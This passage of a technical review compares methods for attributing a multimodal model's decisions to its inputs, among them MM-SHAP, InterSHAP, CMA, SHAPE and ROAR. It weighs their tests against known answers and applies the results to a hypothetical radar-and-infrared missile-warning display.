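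They trained small models on three datasets. B-T4SA contains tweets with images, CMU-MOSEI contains speech with transcripts, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the task is to judge whether the first sentence (the premise) supports or contradicts the second (the hypothesis). These are the results for the models that joined the two inputs at the start, with the scores as percentages of the model's accuracy:

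| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | First modality | Second modality | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-T4SA | 95.0 | image 0.5 | text 64.4 | 1.0 |
| CMU-MOSEI | 80.2 | audio 0.0 | text 11.5 | 0.0 |
| SNLI | 82.5 | premise 21.3 | hypothesis 38.3 | 42.5 |

On the tweets, a model with only the text scored 94.9 percent, so the image's near-zero score makes sense. On CMU-MOSEI, always guessing "positive" is right 71 percent of the time, which left few points to divide among the modalities. That is why the text scored only 11.5 even though it was the only modality that mattered. On SNLI, the premise's score is almost exactly half the cooperation score. A Shapley value is a modality's separate effect plus half the interaction, so the premise must have had almost no effect except in combination with the hypothesis.

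On SNLI, models that processed the sentences separately and joined them only at the last step had a cooperation score of 10.6 and an accuracy of 69.8 percent. Separate processing makes it easier to trace a decision to its sources, but here it lowered accuracy by more than 12 points.

### When swaps cancel or dilute each other

Hu and colleagues object that the Perceptual Score mixes swaps between cases with the same right answer and swaps between cases with different ones. They argue that the two kinds of swap have opposite effects, which can cancel and hide a modality's influence. They propose reporting a separate score for each kind.

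Their measurements show more dilution than cancellation. On B-T4SA, swapping in text from a tweet of the same class did not reduce accuracy, and swapping in text from another class removed 97 percent of the model's accuracy. The ordinary Perceptual Score was 65 percent, about what a mix of one-third same-class swaps and two-thirds other-class swaps would produce.

Dilution would be much worse in missile warning, because attacks are rare. If 1 percent of the test cases are attacks and a perfect model uses only radar, randomly swapping radar records between cases changes its answer only when an attack receives a quiet record or the reverse, which happens about 2 percent of the time. Accuracy falls from 100 to about 98 percent, so radar scores only 2 points despite being the model's sole input. Dividing that score by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most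 common answer, which is 1 point, gives a meaningless 200 percent. Measuring accuracy on the attacks alone makes the reliance on radar obvious, because it falls from 100 to about 1 percent.

Same-class swaps could also test whether a model confirms that both sensors detected the same missile. If engineers replace the radar record of one attack with that of another, the radar track no longer matches the infrared plume. A model that makes this check should then give a lower confidence score. If the score doesn't change, the model is probably evaluating each sensor's evidence separately.

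The Perceptual Score's developers do not seem to have replied directly to this objection. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) chose swapping over zeros for a different reason, because a blank image is unlike anything in the model's training and the model may respond to it unpredictably. Swapping can also create unrealistic combinations. They don't address the cancellation argument, but they recommend repeating the test within subgroups of the data, which would help with dilution. Hu and colleagues concede that the choice of substitute input needs more thought.

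### Do current models still neglect the image?

The models in these three studies are now obsolete, and recent experiments don't support a general claim that better models rely less on images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 1,116 questions about laboratory data. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 14.5 points on average and shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 38.6 to 18.5 points, evidently because the stronger models were getting more out of the images. However, Han and colleagues had already removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text, which made large losses more likely.

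How much accuracy a model loses without a modality depends heavily on the test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on 522 visual tasks fell from 53.6 to 6.6 percent without the images or video. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six openly available models scored 1 to 9 percent without images on questions designed to require them. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, lost only 3.4 points without images on the multilingual exam questions of *Kaleidoscope* (2025). In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), replacing the sound of video clips with silence lowered accuracy on visual questions by about 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model.

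Madaan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using swaps on 23 benchmarks, and found only four on which models needed both the image and the question. Shortcuts are still a concern, and models can take them through either modality. Models beat chance by 26 points on GQA with the right question and a random image, and by 41 points on MMBench, another general test of image understanding, with the right image and a random question. Larger models were often better at exploiting a single modality, and the newer Qwen3-VL showed similar biases.

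Models can also stay accurate after a modality is removed because they repeat a common answer or guess luckily. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, a 2026 paper, traces many such scores to models that always give the same answer, which happens to match a frequent label. For 2,190 of the 4,751 image questions (46 percent) in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Lucky guesses must account for some of these, because five models had a chance at each question and more than half the questions were multiple-choice or yes/no.

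How researchers present the removal to a model also affects its accuracy. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares two ways of testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without images. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked the model to guess.

### Three methods that ranked the same modality first

In *CERD*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a diagnosis model that estimates missing modalities from the available ones and divides each prediction into contributions from its modalities. They tested it on two datasets with four modalities each, one covering 2,116 people from an Alzheimer's study (ADNI) and the other 3,000 adolescents from a study of brain development (ABCD). The task for the ABCD data was to classify the severity of attention deficit disorder.

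They compared the model's contributions with two sets of Shapley values, one calculated from the performance of a small neural network and the other from the predictions of a set of decision trees. All three methods ranked brain scans first on the Alzheimer's data, and behaviour and environment first on the adolescent data, though the exact percentages differed. Three random rankings would have a 1 in 256 chance of agreeing on first place in both datasets, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

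But Wan and colleagues trained the neural network and the decision trees separately from their own model, so each method described a different model. The methods probably agreed because brain scans contain a lot of useful information about Alzheimer's disease, which any reasonable model will learn to use. The agreement is therefore a finding about the data, and weaker evidence that the contributions correctly describe the model that produced them, since a method that reported only which modality was most informative in general would have agreed just as well.

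The model has a separate branch for each modality and treats the output of the brain-scan branch as the brain scans' contribution. But the modalities exchange information before they reach the branches, so the brain-scan branch may also be using clinical data. Comparing all three methods on the same model would be more informative.

Madaan and colleagues take a majority vote of three models to reduce the influence of any one model, because they want to learn about the benchmarks rather than the models. A missile-warning crew needs to know which sensors its own model relies on. If ten separately trained models all relied on radar, that would show that radar data is useful, but the crew's model might still not use it.

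### From a model's habits to a single alarm

Whole-test-set experiments are most useful before deployment, when no alarm is in progress and there is time for thousands of runs. Engineers could swap radar records among simulated attacks and might find that the model barely uses radar, as Gat and colleagues found with the videos in SocialIQ. They could then look for a shortcut in the simulations or retrain the model. They could also degrade the infrared data and check that reliance on radar increases.

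The results don't transfer to individual decisions, because reliance varies from case to case. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, illustrate this with two video clips from the same category, motorcycling. The motorcycle is hard to see in one clip, but its wheel is clearly visible in the other, so the balance between sound and picture differs. They point out that SHAPE can't detect such differences because it averages over the dataset. Their own score can, but like Chandy and colleagues' score, it can only be calculated when the right answer is known, so a crew could not use it during an alarm.

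Hessel and Lee allow a limited use of EMAP for single cases. An analyst can pick out cases where the model's answer differs from the additive approximation, which indicates that an interaction changed the answer. Hessel and Lee caution that it is hard to draw conclusions from a model's behaviour on individual cases. The method also wouldn't show which sensor supported the answer.

Subgroup averages can describe individual cases more closely than an overall average does. Madaan and colleagues found that on two image benchmarks, models given only the question did barely better than chance overall but much better on questions about relative location. Engineers could similarly report radar reliance by launch region, missile type and weather. But a subgroup average may still not describe an individual case, and engineers can only create subgroups for conditions they thought to include.

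Rare events are the hardest to cover. Suppose a test set of 10,000 cases includes five launches of an unusual missile, and the model gets all five right only because of radar. Without radar it would get all five wrong, but those errors would lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. If the test set included no such launches, radar's score would be the same whether or not the model depended on radar for them.

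## Tests of single-decision attribution against known answers

Several methods estimate how much each modality contributed to a single decision. These estimates are hard to verify for an ordinary trained model because nobody knows the right contributions. Researchers can instead build a classifier that has to rely on one modality, then check whether a method identifies that modality.

### MM-SHAP: adding up words and image patches

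Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, split the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and the image into patches, usually 16, and estimate a Shapley value for every part. To remove a token they replace it with a mask symbol, and to remove a patch they set its pixels to zero. They then add up the values in each modality without their signs:

text share = Σ |token values| / ( Σ |token values| + Σ |patch values| )

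With 40 parts there are about a trillion combinations to run, so Parcalabescu and Frank sampled 81 of them. The sampling errors largely average out over a dataset but remain in the score for a single decision. For their individual examples, they used ten times as many samples.

Taking the absolute value of each part's contribution before summing can give a large share to a modality that has no net effect. Suppose one image patch adds 4 to a score and the other patches add nothing, while eight text tokens add 0.5 each and eight subtract 0.5 each. The text's contributions cancel out, yet the text receives 8 of the 12 units, or 67 percent. That answer is defensible for Parcalabescu and Frank, who want to know whether a model uses a modality at all, in either direction. But it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the text supported the verdict.

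Parcalabescu and Frank had no known answers to check MM-SHAP against, so they compared its results with an even split, assuming that image and text should contribute equally when a model judges whether a caption matches a picture. They therefore could not settle a disagreement with Gat and colleagues, who had found that the model LXMERT relies more on text. Parcalabescu and Frank cite a text share of 41.9 percent as evidence that it relies more on images, but that figure comes from matching captions to pictures. On VQA, the question-answering task that Gat and colleagues used, MM-SHAP gave text a 51.5 percent share, so the two methods may not disagree much.

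### InterSHAP: treating each modality as one unit

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, remove whole modalities and report interaction separately. For two modalities, their calculation gives the same three terms as the Shapley-Taylor index. InterSHAP is the absolute value of the interaction term divided by the sum of the absolute values of all three terms.

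The global version averages each term over the dataset before dropping its sign, so interactions of +4 in one case and −4 in another cancel to zero. The local version drops the signs within each case, and is the one that would apply to a single alarm.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested both versions on 20,000 artificial cases in which each modality was a list of about 100 numbers. In one dataset, a single modality contained all the information, so the interaction should be 0 percent. In another, the answer followed an exclusive-or rule across the two modalities, so the interaction should be 100 percent. They scored the rule itself as if it were a model, which meant the correct result was known for certain. They also scored a neural network trained on the data. The figures after ± show the spread between cases.

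| Where the information was | Rule, global (%) | Rule, local (%) | Network, global (%) | Network, local (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one modality | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 ± 5.2 |
| Only in the combination | 99.7 | 96.9 | 98.0 | 85.8 ± 12.1 |
| The same in both | – | – | 38.6 | 37.3 ± 25.0 |
| Nowhere (random data) | – | – | 57.8 | 40.0 ± 13.3 |

The method clearly works on the rule. For the network, the scores for individual cases are much more scattered than the global figures suggest. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to the network rather than the method. They may well be right, but the true interaction in each of the network's decisions is unknown, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

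The redundant data has no known answer either. A network can solve that task with the first modality, the second or both, and Wenderoth and colleagues say it is unclear how much interaction to expect. The same problem arises when two sensors both clearly show an attack. On the random data, the network had nothing real to learn and could only guess, yet its average confidence was 79.8 percent and the attributions for its guesses looked as orderly as any others.

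Results were less clear with more modalities, which matters for a system with several satellites and radars. On the data that required combining modalities, the network's global score fell from 98.0 percent with two modalities to 88.8 with three and 64.1 with four. Part of the reason is that the answer is "true" only if exactly one modality contains a 1, so two 1s make it "false" whatever the remaining modalities contain. The network also learned the larger tasks less well. Wenderoth and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a fault in InterSHAP, which measures interactions only between pairs.

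### CMA: editing the input until the verdict changes

Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), the method Hasić and colleagues developed, uses nearly the same arithmetic as InterSHAP, applied to log-odds. Its main novelty is the substitute input. Instead of zeros or an average, CMA uses a realistic input that would have led to a different verdict:

1. Two generative models, one for images and one for text, propose edits to the original input. The classifier's scores steer the search towards edits that make the original verdict less likely.
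2. CMA accepts an edited input if the verdict changes and stays changed when the image model adds noise to the picture and reconstructs it several times.
3. The classifier then scores four combinations: the original image and text, the original image with edited text, the edited image with the original text, and both edited.
4. CMA averages the scores over several accepted edits and computes the image effect, text effect and interaction.

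If the search finds no edit that changes the verdict, CMA uses the edit that lowered the score most and marks the search as unsuccessful. The classifier can be a black box as long as it returns class scores.

The edits also identify the evidence behind a verdict, such as a particular mark in an X-ray. But they make the third step a poor test of whether a single sensor is sufficient for the verdict. In a missile-warning version, the run that restores the radar data would pair it with an infrared record edited to look like a night without an attack. That record is evidence against an attack, whereas a true test of radar alone would include no infrared evidence for or against one.

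The search can also miss a modality, because it does not have to edit both. Suppose a warning model reports an attack only when both sensors show one. CMA might change the verdict by erasing the infrared plume and leaving the radar record unchanged. Swapping the original and edited radar data would then have no effect, because they are identical. If the original event scores +4 and the edited one −4, infrared's effect is 8, while radar's effect and the interaction are both zero. The display would credit infrared with 100 percent of a verdict that required both sensors. Averaging over several edits would reduce this error if some of them changed the radar record.

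### Two classifiers with opposite right answers

Hasić and colleagues built two classifiers on top of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model that accepts images. Each input paired a coloured picture of a digit with a text record containing a second number, chosen independently of the first. One classifier learned to report the number in the picture, and the other learned to report the number in the text. The text gives no information about the number in the picture, so the first classifier could not have reached 95.4 percent accuracy without the image. The second was 100 percent accurate.

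They then applied seven single-decision methods to 100 inputs per classifier and repeated the procedure with three random seeds. A method was correct on an input if it ranked the right modality first.

| Method | Correct, image classifier (%) | Correct, text classifier (%) | Mean text share, image classifier (%) | Mean text share, text classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
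| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 | 36.9 | 48.4 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| EAGLE | 67.7 | 93.7 | 44.1 | 69.3 |
| MultiViz | 57.3 | 100 | 48.3 | 73.5 |
| InterSHAP | 100 | 100 | 1.8 | 91.9 |
| CMA | 100 | 100 | 4.9 | 88.5 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the rate at which the score changes with it, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for parts of the input from random perturbations. Both would have looked excellent if Hasić and colleagues had tested only the classifier that depended on the image. But a method that always gave the image all the credit would score 100 percent on that classifier and 0 on the one that depended on the text. Input×Gradient comes close to this, giving the image 83.9 percent of the credit on average when the classifier depended on the image and 77.3 percent when it depended on the text. MM-SHAP instead gave the text more than half the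 credit on both classifiers.

The lean probably comes from how the methods combine small parts into modalities. Pictures and texts differ in the number of parts and the size of the values in each part, so the totals can differ even when one modality has no influence. InterSHAP and CMA avoid this problem because they replace a whole modality at once. The other methods still responded to the change of classifier. MM-SHAP's text share rose by about 10 points, and a threshold of 60 percent might have separated the classifiers better than the 50 percent threshold implied by ranking the modalities. Engineers would have to test the method on models with known answers to know where to set the threshold.

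SHAPE, the accuracy-based method of Hu and colleagues, produces one result per dataset, so it cannot be scored by percentage correct. On the text classifier, it assigned 91.6 percent to text. On the image classifier, it assigned only 10 percent to the image and 87.8 percent to the interaction, although the task required no interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues had similar trouble with SHAPE on their one-modality data, which they attribute to how it masks inputs and calculates its baseline. For instance, if the image classifier performed badly with blank text, SHAPE would count the mere presence of text as essential.

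The perfect scores need some caution. A method with no errors on 100 inputs could still have a true error rate of about 3 percent, and the repeated seeds do little to reduce this uncertainty because they reuse the same classifiers. The task was also the easiest of its kind, since one modality was irrelevant by design. Hasić and colleagues trained a third classifier that had to report both numbers. It needs both modalities equally, so it has no dominant one to find, and it does not appear in the comparison.

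### Planted shortcuts and unusual profiles

In a second set of tests, Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. For digits, a small mark in the corner of the picture indicated a zero in 2 percent of inputs, and a line of text naming a site revealed the digit in another 2 percent. For OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, they stamped a hospital marker on 6 percent of the images as a sign of the label "abnormal". They then gave the classifiers inputs in which the shortcut contradicted the other evidence, and kept those on which the classifier followed the shortcut. The classifiers followed 83 percent of the corner marks, 77 percent of the site lines and 97 percent of the hospital markers.

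The attributions shifted in the right direction. The corner mark raised the image's average share from 39.6 to 74.9 percent, and the site line raised the text's share from 41.2 to 72.9 percent. On the X-rays, the classifier normally relied on the report, which had a share of 71.7 percent, but when the hospital marker was present, the image's share was 77.7 percent.

A high share is not suspicious in itself, because sometimes the picture really does settle the matter. Hasić and colleagues therefore look for attributions that are unusual for the model in question. They treat the three signed terms as a point in space and measure its distance from the points of a reference population, 200 inputs for digits and 100 for X-rays. The distance is to the 25th-nearest point. Each population included only four examples of each shortcut, so a shortcut case could not pass as normal by resembling others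 of its kind. These are the percentages of inputs that the method flagged for review at three thresholds:

| Inputs | Strict (5%) | Middle (10%) | Loose (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Digits, mark in the image | 86.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits, line in the text | 61.9 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| X-rays, no shortcut (false alarms) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| X-rays, hospital marker | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |

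The samples were very small, with at most 15 inputs in each digit group and 10 in each X-ray group. If there are no false alarms in 15 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 18 percent, and for 10 inputs it could be about 26 percent. The evaluation also left out inputs where the shortcut had not swayed the classifier, so it tested only the clearest cases.

InterSHAP separated shortcut cases from normal ones almost as well as CMA. In a random pair of one shortcut case and one normal case, the shortcut case looked more unusual 98.7 percent of the time with CMA and 98.5 percent with InterSHAP for digits, and 100 percent with both for X-rays. CMA's advantage is that it also locates the shortcut. The regions it edited overlapped closely with the planted marks, with scores of 0.97 out of 1 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays.

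Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate inputs can look unusual, and that a common shortcut may go undetected because it is part of the model's usual pattern. Both problems would affect a warning system. If the reference population were ordinary nights, a real attack would probably be flagged simply because attacks are rare. A flag would be more informative if the reference population were simulated attacks, but a verdict that relied on a shortcut present throughout the simulations would look typical.

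Hasić and colleagues list several other limits. CMA depends on the quality of its generative models and on whether its search succeeds. An edit that changes the verdict need not be medically meaningful, and the attributions describe the classifier, not the causes of a disease. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers with planted shortcuts. Explaining one input takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor, which they consider better suited to offline audits. In missile warning, that delay would use up much of the time a crew has. InterSHAP needs only four runs for two modalities. Using CMA for missile warning would also require generative models of radar and infrared data, and engineers would have to show that the edits were physically realistic.

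### Corruption tests and other indirect checks

Hasić and colleagues also corrupted one modality in steps of 10 percent and found that its share fell towards zero. The endpoint proves little, because blanking one modality completely gives the other 100 percent by construction, however weak its evidence. The intermediate steps are more informative, though Hasić and colleagues claim only that they show sensitivity to corruption, not faithfulness.

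Another experiment used Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 published dermatology cases. The average share that CMA attributed to the text rose from 29.8 percent for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7 percent for the longest. A longer description doesn't guarantee that the model used it more, so the experiment had no known answer for checking the claim by Hasić and colleagues that CMA "correctly quantifies" the shift. The result is plausible and fits earlier research on how such models use text.

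Deletion tests are another common check when the answer is unknown. Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, ranked positions in speech, sound and video by how much the model's output changed when they hid each one. They then deleted the top-ranked positions together. The probability of the predicted class fell by 0.137 on average, compared with 0.024 when they deleted positions in random order. The difference is large, but the ranking and the test both measure what happens when positions disappear, so a model that reacts strangely to missing data could easily pass.

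Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, point out that when a picture and its caption are mismatched, many attribution methods still produce what they call "forced explanations", highlighting parts of one as if they corresponded to the other. Swapping radar records between attacks, which was suggested earlier as a test of the warning model itself, would also provide mismatched pairs for testing an attribution method.

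### What conformal Shapley intervals guarantee

Chandy and colleagues calculate their ranges for Shapley values using conformal inference, which works out from past cases how wide a range must be to contain the true value in, say, 90 percent of new ones. They use half of the past cases to train a separate predictor for each combination of modalities, so two sensors would require four predictors, including one that uses neither. They use the other half to calculate the Shapley values and learn how the upper and lower limits vary with the features of the input. For a new event, they use the limits that match its features.

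The guarantee has this form:

probability that the interval contains the true value ≥ 1 − α − correction

Here α is the permitted miss rate, 0.1 for a 90 percent interval, and the correction allows for smoothing in the estimated limits. The result holds if new cases come independently from the same distribution as the old ones. A weaker form holds if the mix of inputs changes, as long as the relation between the inputs and the outcome stays the same and the new mix is a reweighting of the old one. For example, the new mix can contain more launches from submarines than the past cases did, but not a type of missile that they lacked.

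Chandy and colleagues describe the guarantee as conditional on the observed features. It is stronger than an average over all cases because it also applies to weighted groups of similar inputs, but it is still an average over a group. If an analyst narrows the group to events almost identical to the present one, the correction can become large enough to make the guarantee worthless, because the formula divides the correction by the group's average weight. A 90 percent interval for a single alarm therefore means that the procedure succeeds in about 90 percent of comparable cases, not that this particular interval has a 90 percent chance of being right.

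The interval also describes a Shapley value that measures how useful the radar data is to a family of models, because each combination of modalities has its own predictor. The fused model on a crew's screen could use the same data quite differently. Chandy and colleagues' main experiments measure how well predictors perform with only the most useful modalities, for example when each modality is one of nine patches of a handwritten digit. They don't test whether the fused model uses the data differently, or how often the intervals contain the true values.

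A guarantee on a model's predictions does not extend to its attributions either. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) presents a fusion method that produces calibrated predictions and estimates each modality's uncertainty. The paper describes the uncertainty estimates as independent of the coverage guarantee on the predictions.

### Independent tests and sensor data

InterSHAP has the best record of independent testing among these methods, because it got every input right in a test by Hasić and colleagues, who had no stake in its success. CMA's known-answer results appear to come only from its own developers. *GridVQA-X* (2026) provides another test, with one model trained to use the intended objects in a picture and another trained to use a misleading cue. It covers InterSHAP, EMAP and three methods that highlight individual regions, but not CMA.

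Several other papers use InterSHAP without testing it. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a new training method raised the InterSHAP score from 5.78 to 7.32 percent on one dataset and from 1.34 to 2.54 percent on another, and treats this as evidence of richer interaction. *MSCR* (2026) uses the score the same way for sound and video. Both assume that InterSHAP can measure small differences reliably, but the known-answer tests checked values near 0 and 100 percent. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a study of brain tumours, at least compared three substitute inputs: averages, shuffled data and zeros.

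Tests against known answers seem to be rare for sensor data. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025), which splits the output of driving networks into camera and radar parts, states that there is no standard way to validate such a split. It instead replaces the radar input with one from an unrelated scene and checks whether the radar part of the output changes while the camera part stays the same. A method that keeps the two parts separate could pass this test and still overstate radar's contribution in every scene.

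Two other projects come closer to what a crew wants to know, although neither tests an attribution method. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) records which of two detectors, one for the camera and one for lidar (a laser scanner), found each of about 400,000 labelled road objects. For each object, this gives a known answer to whether either sensor alone was enough to detect it. *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (2025) combines seismic, crater, satellite radar and other evidence on the size of the 2020 Beirut explosion. It compares the fused estimate with the estimate from each source alone, and one of its simulated scenarios adds a shared error to three of the sources. Engineers could use the same design to test what a warning display shows when both sensors share an error.

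### Why dominance is easier to establish than support

To name the dominant modality, a method only has to rank the two modalities correctly. On the controlled classifiers, CMA gave the relevant modality about 88 percent and the irrelevant one about 5, so even an error of 20 points would not have changed the ranking. To certify that both modalities supported a verdict, a method would have to show that the weaker one also contributed. Because CMA gave about 5 percent to an irrelevant modality, a crew whose display credited radar with 5 percent could not tell whether radar had provided a little support or none.

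Larger shares can be ambiguous too. In event A from the theory section, either sensor alone was enough for a score of +4. Each sensor's effect is 8 and the interaction is −8, so radar, infrared and the interaction each get a third. Another event could have the same fused score with all three terms at about +2.7. The shares would again be a third each, but either sensor alone would leave the score at −1.3, a 21 percent probability of attack. Readers can distinguish the two events from the signed terms but not from the shares in the comparison table.

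In Wenderoth and colleagues' redundant data, both modalities contained the same information, so either could have supported the answer, but the network relied mostly on one. On average, that modality raised the predicted probability by 0.27, the interaction raised it by 0.19, and the other modality raised it by only 0.03. These figures may describe the network's behaviour accurately, but they don't measure how much evidence each modality contained.

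Engineers could test for support directly with two more controlled classifiers, one that reports an attack if either sensor shows evidence of it and another that requires evidence from both. Neither classifier has a dominant modality, but engineers would know whether one sensor's evidence is sufficient for each. A method suitable for confirming an attack would have to distinguish between the two classifiers on individual inputs, which is harder than any test in the CMA comparison.

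## Sources of error in attribution

Most attribution methods estimate what a model would do without some of its data, but the model still needs an input in place of the removed data. The choice of substitute can change the result as much as the choice of attribution formula.

### One event, two substitute inputs

Suppose a model gives an event a fused log-odds of +4, and an analyst wants to know what the infrared data contributed. The analyst keeps the real radar record and tries two substitutes for the infrared frame. One is a blank frame, which the model treats as a switched-off sensor. The other comes from a night when the satellite had a clear view and there was no launch.

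| Infrared input | Score | Infrared's leave-one-out effect | Does radar alone reach +3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frame | +4 | – | – |
| Blank frame | +4 | 0 | Yes |
| Frame from a quiet night | −2 | 6 | No |

With the blank frame, infrared contributed nothing and the radar data was sufficient for an attack verdict. With the quiet frame, infrared contributed 6 and the radar data was not sufficient. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The blank frame shows what the model's verdict would have been if the satellite had been off, which is the case that matters for single-sensor sufficiency. The quiet frame shows whether the verdict would have been the same if the satellite had been on and detected nothing. A crew might want both results, but a display labelled "infrared contribution" wouldn't show which one it was reporting.

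The quiet frame can also give credit to a sensor that detected nothing. Suppose cloud hid the launch area, so the real infrared frame contained no evidence either way. The blank frame correctly gives infrared an effect of 0. The quiet frame gives it an effect of 6 merely because the infrared data didn't contradict the radar.

A blank frame isn't always neutral either. An enemy planning an attack has a reason to disable a satellite first, so a model could reasonably learn to treat an unexpected outage as a warning sign. Part of the +4 would then come from the outage, and the radar data would look like stronger evidence than it was.

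Averaging the scores over many substitutes hides the choice of substitutes, but the result still depends on it. If four-fifths of the substitutes are quiet frames and one-fifth are blank, the average score is −0.8 and infrared's effect is 4.8. A different mix would change these figures. Averaging the frames themselves is worse, because an average of hundreds of launches would show faint smears of heat in many places at once, which no satellite would record.

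Checking that the contributions add up does not reveal a poor substitute. Hasić and colleagues point out that their three terms always sum to the fused score minus the score with both substitutes, even when their search has failed to find an edit that changes the verdict.

### Inputs outside the training data

Training determines how a model responds to inputs like its training examples, but its response to other inputs depends largely on how it happens to extrapolate. A blank frame may be unlike any frame in the training data, and a real frame from another night, paired with tonight's radar record, may form a combination unlike any in the training data.

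*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. If an analyst keeps the first two inputs and takes the third from another case, the third will almost certainly not equal their product. The model has learned little about such combinations, but its outputs for them still affect the explanation.

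*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, the camera and lidar study mentioned earlier, also explains which attributes of an object predict that a sensor will miss it. One is the number of laser points that hit the object. For a pedestrian 45 metres away, ordinary Shapley methods can substitute the count from a truck close to the car, which may be in the hundreds. The study avoids this mismatch by drawing substitutes only from objects in the same distance range.

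Some unfamiliar pairs of sensor readings can occur in missile warning. For example, a crew would see a radar track with a quiet infrared frame if the radar mistook a satellite for a warhead. The model can learn to handle such false alarms if the training simulations include them. But if both sensors detect every simulated attack and neither detects anything otherwise, the model's score for a mismatched pair is a guess, and an attribution based on that score is no more reliable.

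### The retraining test

Researchers first measured the size of this problem by deleting the top-ranked pixels from images and recording how far a model's accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) suspected that accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike those the model was trained on.

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right on 76.68 percent of intact ImageNet photographs but only 0.5 percent of photographs in which 90 percent of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced with a constant value. New copies trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 percent accuracy. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of the useful information, and the original model had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

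One remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains new models from scratch and measures their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. By this measure, several popular attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, were no better than a random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining mattered with a small artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. As they deleted those features, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, making the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until they reached the informative features.

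Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the attribution method explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant piece of information is removed. Both limits would be serious for two sensors. Suppose a warning model relies entirely on radar, although infrared carries the same information. A new model trained without radar would learn to use infrared and lose almost no accuracy, so radar would appear not to matter in this test. The new model would give a per-sensor verdict for infrared, which might be useful in itself.

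An attribution map can get a better ROAR score without being a better explanation. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved the scores of maps by processing them in ways that could not add any information about the model. They traced the improvement to ROAR's bias towards blurry maps.

### Missingness bias and its remedies

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that an image classifier can use a blacked-out area as evidence. When they blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, a ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing. Across many photographs, the model's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons, a distortion the paper calls missingness bias.

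LIME scores regions of an image by switching them on and off, filling the missing regions with a colour. In a test with eight different fill colours, the lists of most important regions agreed little better across colours than random lists would have. For the model tested, the explanation depended more on the arbitrary choice of colour than on the photograph.

One remedy is to delete the input without replacing it. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches, so Jain and colleagues were able to leave some out. The transformer mostly kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. Its LIME explanations were perfectly consistent, but only because there was no replacement colour to choose. The deletion test gives better evidence that the explanations were right, because removing the regions they ranked highest changed the transformer's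 predictions faster than removing random regions did. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also shows transformers keeping correct predictions in cases where a masked ResNet-50 fails.

Engineers could build a fusion model that omits a whole sensor in the same way. But these experiments removed only parts of a single image. A transformer that always received both radar and infrared data in training might still respond badly when one was entirely absent.

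Recent results are a further reason for caution about built-in support for missing data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) compared several remedies for missingness bias on eight medical datasets. On two of them, XGBoost, a decision-tree program, became more biased when its built-in support for missing values was used. Changing the substitute for missing data, for example from black patches to the average pixel value, also gave inconsistent results. The paper's own method, MCal, which leaves the model unchanged and makes a linear adjustment to its output scores, often did better than retraining or redesigning the model.

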